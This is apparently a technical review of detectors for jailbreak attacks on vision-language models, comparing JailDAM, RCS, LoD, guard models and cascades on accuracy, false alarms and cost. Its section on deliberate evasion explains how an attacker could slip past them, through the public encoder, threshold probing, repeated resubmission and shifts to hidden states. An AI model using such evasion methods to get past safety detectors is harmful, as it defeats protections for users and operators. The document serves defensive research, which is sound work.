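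Hua and colleagues offer two scores for the shortened hidden state z. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) measures the Mahalanobis distance D to each training dataset and computes

s_MCD = min over harmless datasets D(z) − min over harmful datasets D(z).

If the closest harmless dataset is at a distance of 12 and the closest harmful one is at 9, the score is 3. A higher score means the input is relatively closer to known harmful data.

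The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible if a dataset has fewer examples than the 256 entries in each vector. This is the case for MM-Vet, which has 218 training examples, and DAN, which has 150. MCD solves this by mixing each covariance matrix with a simple one that treats all directions alike.

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) makes no assumption about the shape of the datasets. It rescales z to length 1 and compares its distances to the 50th-closest harmless example and the 50th-closest harmful one:

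s_KCD = ‖z − z_harmless(50)‖ − ‖z − z_harmful(50)‖.

Using the 50th-closest example instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to a few odd examples. Both scores are rough substitutes for the log-likelihood ratio.

### White-box results on the mixed benchmark

The table shows results for three protected models. The KCD and MCD figures are averages over 20 training runs. For Qwen and InternVL3, another open VLM, the results come from the layer with the best AUROC, except that KCD on InternVL3 uses the same layer as MCD.

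| Protected model | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | GradSafe | 96.9% | 64.9% | 0.754 |
| LLaVA | HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
| LLaVA | KCD, layer 16 | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| LLaVA | MCD, layer 16 | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | GradSafe | 85.1% | 44.7% | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HiddenDetect | 85.4% | 37.3% | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KCD, layer 21 | 96.1% | 17.8% | 0.963 |
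| Qwen2.5-VL | MCD, layer 22 | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |
| InternVL3 | KCD, layer 21 | 97.5% | 15.5% | 0.926 |
| InternVL3 | MCD, layer 21 | 95.2% | 17.0% | 0.962 |

The rankings are good, but the false positive rates are still high, at about 18% to 25% across the three Qwen layers that Hua and colleagues report. JailDAM-RCS has a similar rate of 24.4%. Hua and colleagues set the thresholds on data from the training collections, while all the harmless test inputs came from other collections. Hidden states therefore reduce the problem of unfamiliar harmless inputs but don't remove it.

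The rates also vary between runs. For KCD on LLaVA's layer 16, the rate averages 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. Hua and colleagues suspect that the projection causes this variation, because it has about a million weights but was trained on only 2,000 examples. An operator who trained the detector once could get a rate of 4% or 16%, and would need to test it on a set of harmless inputs to find out which.

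An AUROC near 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the detector would catch most attacks at a false positive rate below 1%, though Hua and colleagues argue that it does. LoD's results on MML show why it doesn't. If all attacks scored above 98.6% of harmless inputs and below the rest, the AUROC would be 0.986, but a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs would catch none of the attacks. MCD probably does better than that, but the paper doesn't report its recall at such a threshold.

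### How much of the gain comes from the internals?

MCD on LLaVA differs from the original JailDAM by using harmful examples, reading hidden states, learning a projection and scoring inputs differently. JailDAM-RCS helps separate the effects of these changes because it adds harmful examples but keeps the CLIP embeddings. That change alone raises the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915, which is 64% of the way to MCD's 0.986. The other changes together account for the remaining 0.071.

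Hua and colleagues also ran both scores without the learned projection, using either the raw hidden states or hidden states reduced to fewer dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that does not use the labels. The table gives the AUROC for layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 20 of InternVL3. For PCA, it shows the best result from the four sizes.

| Hidden states | LLaVA, KCD | LLaVA, MCD | InternVL3, KCD | InternVL3, MCD |
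|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.961 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.810 |
| Shortened with PCA | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| Learned projection | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.950 |

LLaVA's raw hidden states score 0.035 to 0.046 higher than JailDAM-RCS. InternVL3's raw hidden states score at least 0.07 lower than JailDAM-RCS, and they score higher only with the learned projection. So hidden states contain useful information, but a detector may need labelled harmful examples to extract it.

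Even these differences combine the effects of the hidden states and the scoring method, because Hua and colleagues did not run KCD or MCD on CLIP embeddings. The earlier comparison on JailDAM's own setup best isolates the effect of the hidden states. In that comparison, LLaVA's hidden states outperformed FLAVA's embeddings by 0.017 with the Mahalanobis detector and by 0.077 with kNN. But that test was too easy to show how much internals help on harder inputs.

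LoD's classifiers learn from only 100 harmful requests. Liang and colleagues tested whether training its autoencoder on them too would improve detection, by adding a penalty whenever it rebuilt a harmful request too well. The average AUROC rose slightly on LLaVA and CogVLM but fell on Qwen, from 0.984 to 0.973. Detection of MML improved on all three models, while detection of JOOD, which disguises harmful content by transforming the input, got worse on all three. Once the classifiers have learned from the harmful examples, using them in the autoencoder as well mainly shifts errors from one attack to another.

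Neither paper compares its detector with a recent guard model such as SingGuard or Shieldstral, which are black-box and trained on far more harmful examples. But CrossGuard, another black-box guard, missed far fewer of the pairs in SIUO than HiddenDetect, so the right training data can matter more than access to internals.

### Attacks spread over several turns

Hua and colleagues' detectors missed multi-turn attacks until they had 5 to 10 training examples. These attacks come from SafeMTData, a collection in which each request seems harmless but the conversation gradually becomes malicious. Hua and colleagues tested KCD and MCD on 100 samples, with 0 to 50 others in the training data, and repeated each test five times. If all 100 test samples were attacks, as the set-up suggests, the 11.2% accuracy without examples means the detector missed about 89 of them.

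Hua and colleagues attribute the recovery to a few examples being enough to estimate the average and spread of a new kind of attack. This can't fully explain the recovery for KCD, which uses the 50th-closest harmful example. With only five new examples, at least 45 of the 50 closest harmful examples must be of other kinds. Unless Hua and colleagues used a smaller number for this test, the improvement must come mainly from retraining the projection, which moves multi-turn attacks closer to other harmful inputs.

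The test also doesn't show what the projection learned. None of the harmless test sets in the main benchmark consists of long conversations, so a detector that flagged every gradually developing conversation as an attack would do well on both the new attacks and the original data. Adding harmless conversations of similar length and style would show whether the detector can distinguish them from attacks.

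### Do the detectors recognise harm or wording?

A classifier trained on hidden states, often called a probe, can pick up any difference between its harmful and harmless examples. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hua and colleagues cite, suggests that such probes may rely on trigger words and other surface patterns, and so fail when the inputs change. Like most such work, the paper concerns text-only models.

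LoD's harmful training examples are AdvBench requests for help with crimes, while its harmless ones are questions such as whether a vehicle in a picture is tall, so its classifiers could be separating the two sets by wording or topic. The classifiers exceed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that images help the model form a concept of safety early. But Hua and colleagues describe the early layers of LLaVA as encoding mostly low-level features, without the abstraction needed to judge safety. If Hua and colleagues are right, the early classifiers probably rely on wording or topic.

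Liang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced AdvBench with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. LoD is therefore less likely to depend on AdvBench's particular phrasing, but both collections differ from GQA's picture questions in the same obvious ways.

RCS guards against this problem when it chooses a layer, because the paired requests are nearly identical in wording. But its projection is trained to tell whole datasets apart, and datasets also differ in format and style. Removing that part of the training lowered KCD's AUROC from 0.969 to 0.892 in a separate test. The benchmark includes XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, but these requests and their harmful counterparts make up less than a quarter of the benchmark, and the paper gives no separate score for them.

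Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, examined eight text-only models and found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce distinct patterns in the models' hidden states. Some of the models, such as GPT-J, had no safety training, so in those models the pattern can't come from a learned tendency to refuse. It could reflect the unusual style of jailbreak prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer that separates the two groups well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

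They also tried skipping the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak, using a version of Llama without its safety training. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. These layers therefore seem to play some part in how the model follows a jailbreak, even if the pattern that identifies them partly reflects style.

### Who can use these methods?

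Companies that run their own models can use GradSafe, HiddenDetect, LoD or RCS, and so can anyone who downloads an open model such as LLaVA or Qwen. Customers who use a proprietary model through an API usually can't run these detectors on that model. A white-box detector also fits only one model, so a provider that replaces its model has to choose the layers and train the detector again.

API customers may still get much of the benefit. They could run an open VLM alongside the proprietary one, send it the same inputs and apply RCS to the open model's hidden states. This would be a black-box detector, because it needs nothing from the protected model.

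Hua and colleagues' results suggest how well LLaVA's hidden states could be used to detect harmful inputs to a proprietary model. They labeled inputs by source, not by whether an attack succeeded against a particular model, so their AUROC of 0.986 measures how well LLaVA's hidden states separate harmful from harmless inputs, whichever model answers them. Perturbation-based attacks are the main exception, because an attacker could compute the pixel changes against the proprietary model or a similar one, and those changes might have little effect on LLaVA's hidden states. Hua and colleagues conclude that a detector needs the protected model's own internals, but to support this they would have to show that those internals reveal attacks on the model better than another VLM's hidden states do.

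## How well do these detectors withstand deliberate evasion?

The published experiments on JailDAM, RCS and LoD don't show whether these detectors can stop an attacker who knows about them and tries to evade them. All three teams tested their detectors on attacks that other researchers had designed to fool VLMs, without trying to evade a detector.

### Three kinds of test

A test on a new dataset uses inputs from a collection that the detector did not train on. A test on a held-out attack type uses a kind of attack that the researchers excluded from the training data. In a test with an adaptive attacker, the attacker studies or probes the detector and then looks for an input that gets past it. If s is the detector's score and τ its threshold, the attacker needs an input x for which s(x) ≤ τ and the protected model still gives the harmful answer.

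The first two tests measure average performance on a fixed collection of inputs. An adaptive attacker can choose the inputs, so a high average offers much less protection. If a detector catches 95% of the reworded versions of a request and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Errors on similar versions are usually related, which can lower that chance, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

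| | New datasets | Held-out attack types | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Medical images and text instructions, tested by Hua and colleagues | All, because it trains on no attacks | None in the main experiments |
| RCS | Three harmless collections | FigStep, a perturbation-based attack and multi-turn attacks | None |
| LoD | MM-Vet-v2 and MMMU | All six | None |

RCS and LoD were both tested on images with pixel changes computed to alter a VLM's answer, and LoD's AUROC on them was at least 0.975. These attacks weren't adaptive, because the attackers didn't try to lower either detector's score.

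Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't fully anticipate attacks that manipulate the model's internal representations. Hua and colleagues note that attackers could study their method, but argue that the benefits of publishing it outweigh this risk. All three teams have released their code, so an attacker would not have to reimplement it.

ImpForge comes closer to an adaptive attacker because it rewrote harmful requests to get them past an existing text guard. HiddenDetect also missed far more of the rewritten requests, although they were not optimised against it, so an attacker may not need access to a detector to evade it. But the rewriting also made the requests vaguer, and HiddenDetect might have missed vague requests even without any optimisation against a guard.

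### The encoder is public

Nian and colleagues rely on adversarial training to stop perturbation-based attacks, but this makes the protected model more robust, not the detector. JailDAM uses the original CLIP, which anyone can download, so an attacker can calculate, without querying the operator's system, how a pixel change would move an image's embedding.

In a structure-based attack, small pixel changes could also make an image look harmless to CLIP while the protected model could still read the request written in it. The attacker wouldn't know the exact weights of the operator's autoencoder but could train a similar one, since JailDAM requires only harmless inputs and a list of phrases.

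In an early study of hateful memes, *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) measured how much such partial knowledge helps. They changed memes so that classifiers would mistake hateful ones for harmless ones or the reverse. The table shows how many correct classifications they overturned by changing only the image.

| What the attacker has | Correct verdicts overturned |
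|---|---|
| Nothing, so adds random noise | 5–8% |
| Other public image classifiers | 12–17% |
| The classifier's training data | 44% |
| The public image component that the classifier uses | 45% |
| The whole classifier | 98% |

An attacker targeting JailDAM is in a similar position to the attacker with the public image component, who did about as well as one who used the training data to build a substitute classifier.

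All the classifiers did worse when the text was changed as well as the image. When the attacker had access to the training data, changing only the text overturned 16% to 19% of correct verdicts. Changing both overturned 73% for the most vulnerable classifier and 67% for the next. The 44% for image changes is an average over several classifiers, so adding text changes made less difference than a direct comparison with 73% suggests. The classifiers were also only 60% to 70% accurate on unaltered memes, so these percentages can't be used to predict how often an attacker would evade a modern guard.

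### The detector and the protected model can read an input differently

CLIP shrinks every image to a fixed size, usually 224 or 336 pixels on each side. Many newer VLMs, including LLaVA-1.6, process images at higher resolution, so they may read text that is illegible at CLIP's resolution. CLIP's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, fewer than many jailbreak prompts contain. An operator can divide large images and long texts into parts and score each one, but scoring more parts raises the chance of a false alarm.

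The gap is smaller if the detector and the protected model share an encoder. LLaVA receives its images through a version of CLIP, so a pixel change that badly distorts CLIP's output might also prevent LLaVA from reading the request. But LLaVA uses a separate embedding for each patch of the image, while JailDAM uses one for the whole image, so a change could affect JailDAM's embedding without destroying the details LLaVA needs.

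Guard models can have the same problem. A guard and the model it protects may both be VLMs, but if they come from different developers, one may understand a distorted picture or an obscure language that the other doesn't.

### What repeated attempts reveal

An attacker who can see whether the detector blocked an input learns something about its threshold. By testing inputs between a blocked one and an allowed one, the attacker can in principle halve the range containing the boundary with each verdict, so ten verdicts narrow it to about a thousandth of the original distance. A visible score would reveal far more, so an operator using a guard like Shieldstral should keep its scores private.

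Attackers get a less clear signal from JailDAM-D, because a refusal could come from the protected model's own safety training. JailDAM's updates also move its decision boundary, which makes earlier verdicts less useful to attackers, but the updates could also let attackers poison its memory bank.

Because JailGuard changes inputs randomly, an attacker could resubmit a borderline input until it passes. The operator can prevent this by storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical inputs. If the attacker varies the input slightly each time, the operator could limit the number of blocked attempts per account and look for series of near-copies.

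### Do white-box detectors share these weaknesses?

An attacker can learn as much from a white-box detector's verdicts as from a black-box detector's. The main advantage of white-box detectors is that they read the hidden states the protected model uses to answer, so an attacker has to make those states look harmless while keeping enough information in them for a harmful answer.

An attacker who has the protected model's weights can run a copy and calculate its hidden states. The weights of LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and the other models used to test RCS and LoD are public. A company can prevent attackers from running a copy of its model by keeping the weights secret.

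LoD depends partly on attackers not targeting it. An attacker who optimised against the intermediate layers as well as the model's output might remove the traces that LoD detects there. In the earlier example, one layer's classifier gave a jailbreak a probability of 0.60 of being unsafe, compared with 0.05 for a typical harmless input. To reach 0.05, the value w · e + b that goes into the sigmoid must fall from 0.41 to −2.94. The smallest change to the hidden state that achieves this has length

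3.35 / ‖w‖,

and lies entirely along the single direction w. In principle, everything at right angles to w could stay the same. In practice, the attacker can change only the input, and it may be hard to find an input that moves the hidden state in just this way.

LoD also uses many layers. When Liang and colleagues varied the minimum classifier accuracy for including a layer from 80% to 99%, the average AUROC stayed between 0.970 and 0.990 for all three models. LoD therefore doesn't depend on a precise choice of layers, and an attacker would have to change the readings from several layers. But each layer builds on the one before it, so a change in an early layer can carry through to later ones, and the attacker may not have to change each layer separately.

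An attacker can lower MCD, one of the two RCS scores, by moving an input closer to any one harmless dataset, so each dataset that an operator adds to prevent false alarms might also give attackers another way to evade detection. Hua and colleagues found that dividing the harmless data into eight groups and treating the harmful data as one group raised F1 from 0.912 to 0.922. They tested this only on fixed attacks, so it's unclear whether the extra groups would make evasion easier.

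### Robust encoders

One way to strengthen JailDAM would be to replace its image encoder with an adversarially trained version of CLIP. Such training can adjust the encoder φ to minimise

E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²],

where φ₀ is the original encoder, δ is a change to the pixels of image x, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. At each step, training looks for the small change that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The new embeddings stay close to the original ones, so JailDAM could keep its phrases. The operator would have to retrain only the autoencoder, using harmless inputs.

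Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that no allowed pixel change can move an image's embedding by more than r. Its cosine similarity to any phrase p then changes by at most r, because

|(e′ − e) · p| ≤ ‖e′ − e‖ ‖p‖ ≤ r.

If an image has cosines of 0.30 and 0.22 to its two closest phrases and r is below 0.04, the first phrase will stay closer than the second. Adversarial training usually makes r smaller, but doesn't guarantee a particular value for a new image. It also covers only small pixel changes, so an attacker could still redraw the picture or reword the request. Nian and colleagues used the original CLIP in their main experiments, so how much adversarial training would help JailDAM, if at all, is unknown.

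### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict. MMCert, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, does this for models with several kinds of input. It randomly keeps a small part of each input, classifies what remains, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote.

To see how this could work for a detector, suppose that an image has n patches, of which each sample keeps k, and an attacker changes a of them. A text has m words, of which each sample keeps l, and the attacker changes b. The probability that a sample contains no changed part is

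p = [C(n − a, k) / C(n, k)] × [C(m − b, l) / C(m, l)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Samples without changed parts get the same verdict as before, so the attack can reduce the share of votes for "harmful" by at most 1 − p. The majority verdict is certain to stay "harmful" if the original share was above 0.5 + (1 − p).

For example, if each sample keeps 5 of an image's 100 patches and the attacker changes 4 patches, p is 0.81 and the original share must be above 69%. If the attacker also changes one word of a 20-word text, and each sample keeps 5 words, p falls to 0.61 and the required share rises to 89%. Changing both the image and the text therefore weakens the guarantee, and it also caused more errors in the hateful-meme study.

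This guarantee would not help against most of the attacks in this field. Perturbation-based attacks usually change nearly every pixel, which makes p zero. A new structure-based attack may have no earlier version that the detector recognised as harmful, so there would be no correct verdict to preserve. A detector that sees only 5 of an image's 100 patches can also rarely read a request written across it. MMCert's tests were on road segmentation and emotion recognition, where a few patches or sounds can still be informative.

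Later work on jailbreak detection has mostly moved away from robustness certificates like MMCert's, and JailDAM, RCS and LoD don't offer them. Hua and colleagues consider MMCert, JailGuard and GradSafe impractical for services with heavy traffic because these methods need several model runs or gradient computations.

The lemma behind RCS's learning from a few examples limits the error in estimating a score, but it doesn't limit how far an attacker can change that score. It also applies only to inputs within a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the average of a known kind of attack. If the attack varies in two directions and follows a normal distribution, as in Hua and colleagues' illustration, only about 39% of its examples lie that close. Inputs deliberately made to differ from known attacks would be even less likely to fall within that distance.

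### Combining defences

Combining detectors helps most if they miss different attacks. GradSafe and LoD are a promising pair because GradSafe did better on MML for all three protected models, and LoD did better on each of the other five attacks. If each detector had a false positive rate of 1% and an operator blocked everything that either one flagged, the combined rate would be at most 2%. Liang and colleagues did not report testing this combination. An adaptive attacker would have to evade both detectors, but one change to the input might be enough, since both depend on the same model.

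Even when JailDAM-D flags an input, the protected model may still answer it, because JailDAM-D only instructs the model to refuse. The table shows the share of JailBreakV-28K attacks that each model refused in Nian and colleagues' tests.

| Protected model | No defence | JailDAM-D |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51% | 98% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54% | 98% |
| CogVLM | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 100% |

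AdaShield-A, a rival method that relies on refined defence prompts, got CogVLM to refuse 96% of the attacks. JailDAM's score doesn't depend on the protected model, so CogVLM probably answered some attacks that JailDAM had already flagged. An operator could prevent this by blocking flagged inputs outright, but would then also block every harmless input that JailDAM flags by mistake, including those the protected model would have answered.

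Checking the model's answer can catch attacks that get past an input detector. Hua and colleagues mention two systems, SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream, that monitor an answer as the model writes it and stop it if it becomes unsafe. To get past both checks, an attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the request, for instance by having the model write the answer in code. Hua and colleagues consider their detector compatible with this kind of monitoring but did not test the two together.

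## What do delay, computing and false alarms cost in use?

The fastest detectors add a few hundredths of a second to each request, while JailGuard adds 15 seconds or more. False alarms can be a bigger problem for an operator than computing, because most real requests are harmless. At the published error rates of KCD, a white-box detector by Hua and colleagues, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct if one request in a thousand were harmful.

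### Time, memory and access

The table combines measurements from several papers. Its last row draws on three guard models because no single one has a figure for every column. The time in that row is for ResponseGuard, a guard that outputs only a label, introduced in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026).

| Detector | Training | Model calls per input | Added time | Memory | Access to protected model |
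|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 15 minutes | One pass through each CLIP encoder | About 1/60 of VLGuard's time | About 1 GB for CLIP (estimate) | None |
| JailGuard | None | Eight extra answers | 15–21 s | No model of its own | Answers |
| KCD | Small network, 2,000 examples | None extra | 0.026 s | Under 0.015 GB | Hidden states |
| MCD | Small network, 2,000 examples | None extra | 0.036 s | Under 0.015 GB | Hidden states |
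| LoD | 14 s | None extra | 0.25–0.62 s | 0.25 MB of hidden states | Hidden states |
| Guard models | 1.5 hours on four GPUs (ShieldVLM) | One verdict | 0.068 s (ResponseGuard) | One 16 GB GPU (Shieldstral) | None |

Nian and colleagues ran JailDAM on one NVIDIA L20 GPU. The next-fastest detector in their test, VLGuard, is a full VLM, so JailDAM's speed comes mainly from its much smaller model. Hua and colleagues measured 0.64 seconds for one forward pass of LLaVA. If VLGuard took the same time, JailDAM would take about 0.01 seconds.

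KCD and MCD add 4.0% and 5.5% to the time of the forward pass, in which the model processes the input before writing an answer. Hua and colleagues measured this on two RTX 4090 GPUs. Most of the added time goes to the projection network, which took 0.022 seconds for KCD and 0.028 seconds for MCD. Both detectors use the same kind of network, so this 0.006-second gap, which is more than half of the total difference between them, may be measurement noise.

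Liang and colleagues timed JailGuard and LoD on an A800 GPU. LoD took 0.25 seconds with LLaVA. This probably includes LLaVA's forward pass, since LoD's small classifiers need very little time. Yet Hua and colleagues measured more than twice that for the forward pass alone, with the same version of LLaVA. Times from different papers are therefore not comparable, and rankings within one paper are more reliable. In Liang and colleagues' LLaVA test, GradSafe took 0.85 seconds, CIDER 0.91 and MirrorCheck 1.99. GradSafe also needed four GPUs for Qwen2.5-VL.

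These figures also omit waiting time on a busy service. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) explains that processing more requests at once can increase the number completed per second but make each one wait longer. JailGuard could shorten its delay by running its eight copies in parallel, but the protected model would still write nine answers for every input that passes.

LoD can also briefly need far more memory than the table shows. It keeps only the hidden state at the last position, but the program may first hold the states for every position. Those states take up about 0.5 GB for an input of 2,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 4,096 entries.

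Writing out reasoning is the main source of delay in guard models. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares ResponseGuard with a reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens per verdict and takes about 10 seconds, roughly 150 times as long as ResponseGuard. ResponseGuard was less precise on images, however, so more of its alarms there were false. It judges answers rather than inputs, but an input guard of the same size should take about as long.

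*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found the same pattern for social media posts. A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering took nearly four seconds for a post with four images, while the version without reasoning took less than half a second. For most models, the first image added more time than each later one. Detailed instructions can also be expensive. Running GPT-5.6 on the whole benchmark cost $17 when the instructions included only the policy's labels, and $62.65 when they also included rationales and details.

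### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The table applies the error rates from Hua and colleagues' mixed benchmark, including those for their version of JailDAM. The last two rows keep the same recall but assume a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
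| KCD | 10.1% | 941 | 100,899 | 0.9% |
| JailDAM | 27.1% | 706 | 270,729 | 0.3% |
| KCD, hypothetical | 0.1% | 941 | 999 | 49% |
| JailDAM, hypothetical | 0.1% | 706 | 999 | 41% |

The last column is the precision. For a share π of harmful requests, recall r and false positive rate f, it equals

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, KCD's precision is about 90%. Only π differs between that test and the million requests. At least half of the alarms will be correct only if f is no larger than about πr, which here is slightly less than 0.1%.

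The hypothetical rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold also lowers recall. LoD with LLaVA caught 49% of attacks on average at a false positive rate of 1%. On the same million requests, that would produce 487 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 4.6%.

The false positive rate depends on what users send. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.1% of the harmless university-level questions in MMMU, 1.5% of questions about documents in DocVQA and 0.1% of questions about diagrams in AI2D. At these rates, a million harmless requests could produce 61,000 false alarms on a service that receives questions like those in MMMU, but 1,000 on one that receives questions like those in AI2D.

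### Why AUROC hides this

AUROC does not depend on how many requests are harmful, so it can't reveal the effect of a low share. It also averages recall over every possible false positive rate:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ r(f) df,

where r(f) is the recall at false positive rate f. Rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of this range, so recall at those rates hardly affects the AUROC. An operator who can tolerate only 0.1% therefore needs to know the recall at that rate, especially since strict thresholds can miss whole types of attack, as LoD's did with MML.

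### Setting a threshold

Published thresholds often suit the test better than a real service. Hua and colleagues chose theirs to maximise a combination of F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless inputs). This measure gives harmful inputs far more weight than they would have in ordinary traffic. Liang and colleagues set LoD's main threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from about 100 harmless inputs. At that setting, it would flag about 100,000 of the million requests.

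An operator can instead start from the number of false alarms the service can handle. If that is 1,000 per million requests, the threshold should be the score that only 0.1% of harmless inputs exceed. A hundred harmless examples are too few to find that score, since the top 1% of them is a single input. If the true rate were 0.1%, an operator would have about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 harmless inputs, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So the operator needs thousands of harmless inputs to set and check the threshold, preferably recent ones from the same service.

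Another approach is to weigh the two kinds of error. If a missed harmful request costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_false, flagging an input reduces the expected cost when its likelihood ratio satisfies

Λ(x) > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π)/π.

If one request in a thousand is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a detector should flag only inputs that are at least 999 times as likely among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If a miss is 100 times as bad, a ratio of about 10 is enough.

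The same reasoning applies to scores that look like probabilities. Mistral describes Shieldstral's score as calibrated, meaning that it should match the actual frequency of "yes" answers, but calibration on one mixture of inputs doesn't carry over to another. Suppose a guard calibrated on data that is half harmful gives an input a score of 0.9, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, this input has only about a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

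### What can follow a flag

The simplest response to a harmful input is to refuse it. In NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data*, a guide to its guardrail software, a Llama vision model with 90 billion parameters checks each image and text against thirteen categories. If it finds a violation, the user receives a short apology. The software also labels the response as coming from a content filter, so an application can distinguish a block from an ordinary answer. The same model also answers requests, so the check adds a call to it for every input.

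Human review is more careful but becomes impractical when there are many alarms. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing KCD's alarms in the example would take about 850 hours, compared with 16 hours at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Users usually can't wait for a reviewer, so review is better suited to labelling new attacks for the detector or deciding whether to suspend an account.

JailDAM-D instead puts a warning before each flagged input, telling the protected model to apologise and not answer. Nian and colleagues measured F1 from the models' responses, counting a refusal as a prediction of harm. Refusals that come from the model's own safety training therefore also count in JailDAM-D's favour.

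| Protected model | F1, MM-SafetyBench | F1, FigStep | F1, JailBreakV-28K | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 1.0% |
| CogVLM | 0.949 | 0.987 | 0.848 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 1.0% |

The lowest F1 is CogVLM's on JailBreakV-28K, where recall was only 0.75.

The last column is derived from the paper's precision and recall figures and does not appear in the paper itself. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, precision is 0.98 on all three attack sets, although the sets differ greatly in size. This would make sense if Nian and colleagues calculated precision as though half the inputs were attacks. On that assumption, the refusal rate for harmless inputs is 1.9% for all three sets. In the million-request example, about 19,000 harmless requests would then be refused, and precision would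 fall from 0.98 to about 0.05. Unfamiliar harmless inputs would probably make this worse.

AdaShield-S puts a fixed warning before every input, without first checking whether the input is harmful. By the same calculation, it led LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse 14% of harmless inputs and GPT-4o mini to refuse 28%. Limiting the warning to flagged inputs, as JailDAM-D does, therefore seems to avoid most of these refusals. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, JailDAM-D took about 1.2 seconds longer per input than AdaShield-S, and Nian and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect the length of the model's answers. If so, AdaShield-S is faster partly because it makes the model refuse more often, and refusals are short.

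### Cascades of cheap and costly detectors

A flag can also trigger a slower, more accurate check. In such a cascade, a cheap detector screens every input and forwards a share q to a costlier one. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per input, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade of two classifiers that guards Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and forwards about 10% of traffic to it. If the first uses 1 unit per input, the cascade averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 if the second classifier checked everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so making it more efficient would save more than doing the same for the second.

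The first stage can use even less computing if it reads hidden states that the protected model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which such a cascade achieved most of a language model's accuracy with little more computing than the probe alone. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a cascade for Google's Gemini forwards about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash and outperforms Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These two figures are not quite consistent, because forwarding 8% of average inputs would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on everything. The forwarded inputs may be unusually short, or the figures may come from different settings.

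A cascade can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose KCD forwards its 101,840 flagged requests to a guard that catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The guard would raise 894 correct alarms and about 1,009 false ones, a precision of 47%. The real precision would probably be lower, since both detectors may make mistakes on the same images. If the guard were as fast as ResponseGuard, the average added time would be about 0.03 seconds. If it took 10 seconds, the average would be about one second, and nearly all the users who waited the full 10 seconds would have sent harmless requests.

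In a two-stage cascade, the second detector can't catch an attack that the first one doesn't forward. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this effect on requests to websites. Its stronger detector, Jev, caught 99% of an attack type left out of training. When a cheap first stage forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the cascade caught 79% with one first stage and 19% with another. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, so the cascade saves money but misses more attacks.

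One first stage in that study resembles JailDAM because it trained on no attacks and ranked requests by how unusual they were. With this first stage, the cascade caught at least 89% of every attack type left out of training, but only 73% of recent real exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It caught only 29% of the exploits that bypassed a login, because the first stage rated most of these as completely ordinary. JailDAM might similarly fail to forward image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination, since it missed 81% of the pairs in SIUO.

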